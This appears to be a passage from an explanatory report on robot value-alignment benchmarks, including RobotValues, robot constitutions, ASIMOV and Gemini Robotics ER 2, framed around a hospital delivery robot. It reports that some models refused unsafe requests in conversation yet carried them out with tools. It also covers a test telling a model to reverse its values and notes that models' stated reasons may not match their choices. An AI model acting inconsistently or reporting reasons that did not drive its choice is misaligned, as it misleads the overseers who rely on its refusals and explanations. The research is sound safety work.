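| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% |

Six of the ten models did worse than random choice when given conflicting instructions. The higher figures in the middle column are weak evidence that the models follow instructions, because a model that ignored its instructions and always made its usual choice would score 100% there and 0% in the last column.

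Misunderstanding explains only part of the failure. Even when models could correctly name the norm an action served, they followed conflicting instructions in only 15.9% to 29.3% of cases. All ten models did better when the instruction named a specific aim, such as protecting food set aside for someone with an allergy, but the best model reached only 31.2%.

This is a serious weakness in the hospital. A night nurse would tell the robot to put quiet first because it normally puts something else first, and these models usually fail when an instruction conflicts with their normal priorities.

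Training can reduce the problem. After Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18.0% to 77.8% on scenes it had not seen. The same generators produced the training and test scenes, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to those generators. On a separate text benchmark, its accuracy at following a stated value rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

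The benchmark has other limits. Language models wrote the reactions that determine the labels, and two of the researchers checked only about 100 samples at each of four stages. The two researchers agreed closely with the automatic filter on most individual criteria, but less closely on whether a scene should pass overall. The filter's F1 score for that decision, which penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, was 0.68 out of 1. Each action counts towards only one norm, although mopping up a spill might serve several. The tests left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the strongest models of 2026 might do much better than those tested.

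### Written principles

Instead of naming one priority, a designer can give the model a list of rules, called a robot constitution, to read before every question. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions at Google DeepMind by inventing dangerous situations and writing rules to prevent them.

A model suggested dangerous changes to ordinary images from homes and offices, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the changes. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in each scene, along with rules against the bad ones. An image with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

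This produced far too many rules, so a program kept only those that added something new and did not conflict ethically with the rest. A model could then amend each rule by generating a case in which it would go wrong and rewriting it to cover that case. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from making a cut. The amended version lets the robot minimise harm instead.

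The same work produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also includes situations based on injury reports from American hospitals. People judged whether an instruction was undesirable, and a model judged whether it violated the constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched people's. The last column gives the results when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

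| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to treat good as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two percentages in the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution improved agreement by only 4.1 points over having none. Part of that gain may come from a difference in the questions, because a model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule.

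The constitutions helped much more when the model had been told to reverse its values. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still works in that case because applying it requires no judgement about what is good. But the best constitution is as long as a short novel, so a hospital ethics committee would struggle to review it, and the robot would have to process it with every question.

### From good answers to good actions

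A model can recognise a danger and still misjudge what to do about it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. In written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top score was only 74% for judging how an action would affect the risk, and 66% for judging how severe an injury would be after the action.

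The models also had to look at images and point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower in video than in text, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures date from September 2025, and newer models may have improved on some of them.

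All of these tests score a model's answers, but its actions may differ from them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to test whether five models would refuse the same unsafe requests in conversation and when operating software. Some refused requests in conversation but carried them out when given the tools. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests refused in conversation. The study did not involve robots, but a language model can control a robot in much the same way, by calling programs that steer it or move its arm.

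Another difficulty with physical robots is that a single action can immediately change the risks they face, as *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out. This doesn't happen in a multiple-choice test, where the question stays the same whatever the model answers.

#### The newest robot models

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that one model plans the task and talks to people, while another turns its instructions into movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and let it resume work once the area was clear.

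Another Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing actions. According to the company's *Evals*, it measures whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot in an emergency, avoids giving the movement model tasks it can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear.

Hansen and Xu report that the planning model found the moment of a critical event in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a hospital robot travelling at one metre per second noticed a person 0.96 seconds late, it would already have moved almost a metre, the distance that counts as a close pass.

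The hospital couldn't use this model for such work anyway, because the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical tasks, such as those in healthcare. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also warns that the feature for stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Does the wording change the choice?

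The hospital would expect the robot to choose the same route whether its software lists A first or last. Han and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the actions each time, so that a preference for the first item would not distort the averages. They do not report how often a new order changed the answer, but some sets of five answers ended in a tie, so the models did not always choose consistently. Shuffling makes the benchmark fairer, but the order of the list could still affect a robot that asks only once.

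Sermanet and colleagues found that amending a 32-rule constitution five times raised agreement with people from 79.1% to 86.7%, but amending Asimov's laws ten times lowered it from 85.1% to 81.5%. In their tests without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged five of seven dangerous driving commands correctly when asked a plain question, and all seven when the prompt also asked for reasoning and stressed that the situation was real.

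A language model's judgments can vary even for the same object. In live demonstrations, one system approved cutting a banana on one occasion but rejected it on another because it classified the banana as fragile.

Before using a model, a hospital could test whether the order of the routes or the wording of the request affects the model's choice, since neither should. Four routes can appear in 24 orders, so three wordings of the same request give 72 questions. If the model picks route C in 60 of them and something else in the other 12, order or wording is affecting one choice in six. A weighted sum with a clear winner would give the same answer all 72 times. Some fixed methods also depend on order, such as comparing two routes and keeping the winner for the next comparison, but an engineer can work that out from the method itself.

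### What each approach can explain

Older software agents with explicit values make a useful comparison. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You* (2017), designed an agent that chooses meals for an elderly person. Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing is done to promote it. The agent calculates a penalty for each value,

salience × (target − level after the meal)²,

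where salience is how much the value matters in the current situation. If the level is at or above the target, the penalty is zero. The agent adds up the penalties and chooses the meal with the lowest total. Squaring the shortfall gives neglected values more influence, so somebody who has eaten badly all week is more likely to get a healthy meal.

In one example, all four values have a target of 100 and equal salience, taken here as 1. The current levels are 110 for desire (what the person wants to eat), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table shows how each meal changes these levels and the resulting total penalty, calculated from the formula.

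| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the agent chose the local pizza, but by their formula the frozen meal is clearly better. The pizza is better only on desire, which is already above its target and so makes no difference. The paper may have misprinted the levels, or the program may contain an error. Readers can find the discrepancy with simple arithmetic because the values and the rule for combining them are written down.

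The same numbers can show what would have changed the decision, such as a higher salience for wealth. Few elderly people would want an explanation in terms of squared shortfalls, and Cranefield and colleagues left it to future work to turn the numbers into explanations for users.

A language model can explain its decision in terms that a nurse would understand immediately. When somebody asked Sermanet and colleagues' system about using a knife on a hand, it objected, cited the rule against harming living things and suggested taking the hand off the board. But the stated reason may not be what determined the model's choice, and caution is warranted because a model may refuse a request in conversation but still carry it out when it has tools. An engineer can check that the cited rule exists and applies, but finding out whether it affected the choice requires removing the rule and asking again,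 preferably several times.

### Letting a model score and a fixed rule choose

A designer can combine the two approaches by having the model label each action with the norm it serves and having ordinary code pick an action with the requested label. In RobotValues, models often failed to choose the action that served the requested norm, even when they could correctly name the norm an action served. If code made the choice, the model's usual preferences could no longer override the instruction, but they could still affect the labels, and the code would choose wrongly whenever the labels were wrong. Han and colleagues did not try this and instead trained the model to choose better.

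Jindal and colleagues trained a model to list every object in an image, mark whether each one met the robot's limits, and point to the permitted objects. With only 200 training examples, it broke the limits less often than any other model they tested, and its reasoning became half as long.

An engineer can also inspect the list for mistakes. In one example, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the image shows a smoking rope. The model marks a coil of rope on the ground as forbidden, then marks a tan coil, also on the ground, as allowed. These may be two different coils, but the list shows the engineer that the labels need checking. The model still generates the final answer, so it could point to an object it has just ruled out. A few lines of code could use the list to prevent that.

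In the hospital example, a language model could score each route for quiet using the map, the time and recent camera images. It should score each route separately, so that the order of the routes can't affect the results. The robot would calculate timeliness and safety as before, then combine the scores using fixed weights. To make quiet count double at night, the nurse would change a weight rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction.

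The gap between the top two totals determines how accurate the model's scores have to be. At night, C totals 26 points and D, the next best, totals 22. Each point of quiet counts twice, so the model could score C's quiet up to two points too low without D overtaking it. In the daytime, when the weights are equal, C leads by only one point, and scoring it more than one point too low would move it out of first place. If repeated scores for the same route vary by more than the margin, the robot has a reason to ask a person.

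The model could instead check a route that a fixed procedure has chosen. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, although they built only the part that checks commands against a constitution. Their system can give commands a violation score, which was 0% for cutting a banana and 92% for cutting a hand. The hospital could have ACCEPT reject any route that scored above 20%, for example.

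However, this score measures how confident the model is that a command breaks a rule, not how much harm would result. A squeaky wheel that certainly breaks a noise rule could score 95%, while a shortcut that might injure somebody could score 30%. The robot therefore shouldn't use the score to rank routes. The violation scores in the rulebooks for self-driving cars can be used this way because they increase with the seriousness of the violation.

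A language model might also spread its scores for quiet more widely than the staff would, giving quiet extra weight. The hospital can reduce this by describing to the model one corridor that deserves a 0 and another that deserves a 10, and by using real measurements wherever the robot has them.

The model could still help identify values that nobody has thought of. Once a month, the hospital could give it a sample of the robot's trips and ask what harm the trips might have caused that the robot doesn't score. If the answer included noise, the staff could decide whether to make quiet a mission value and how much weight to give it.
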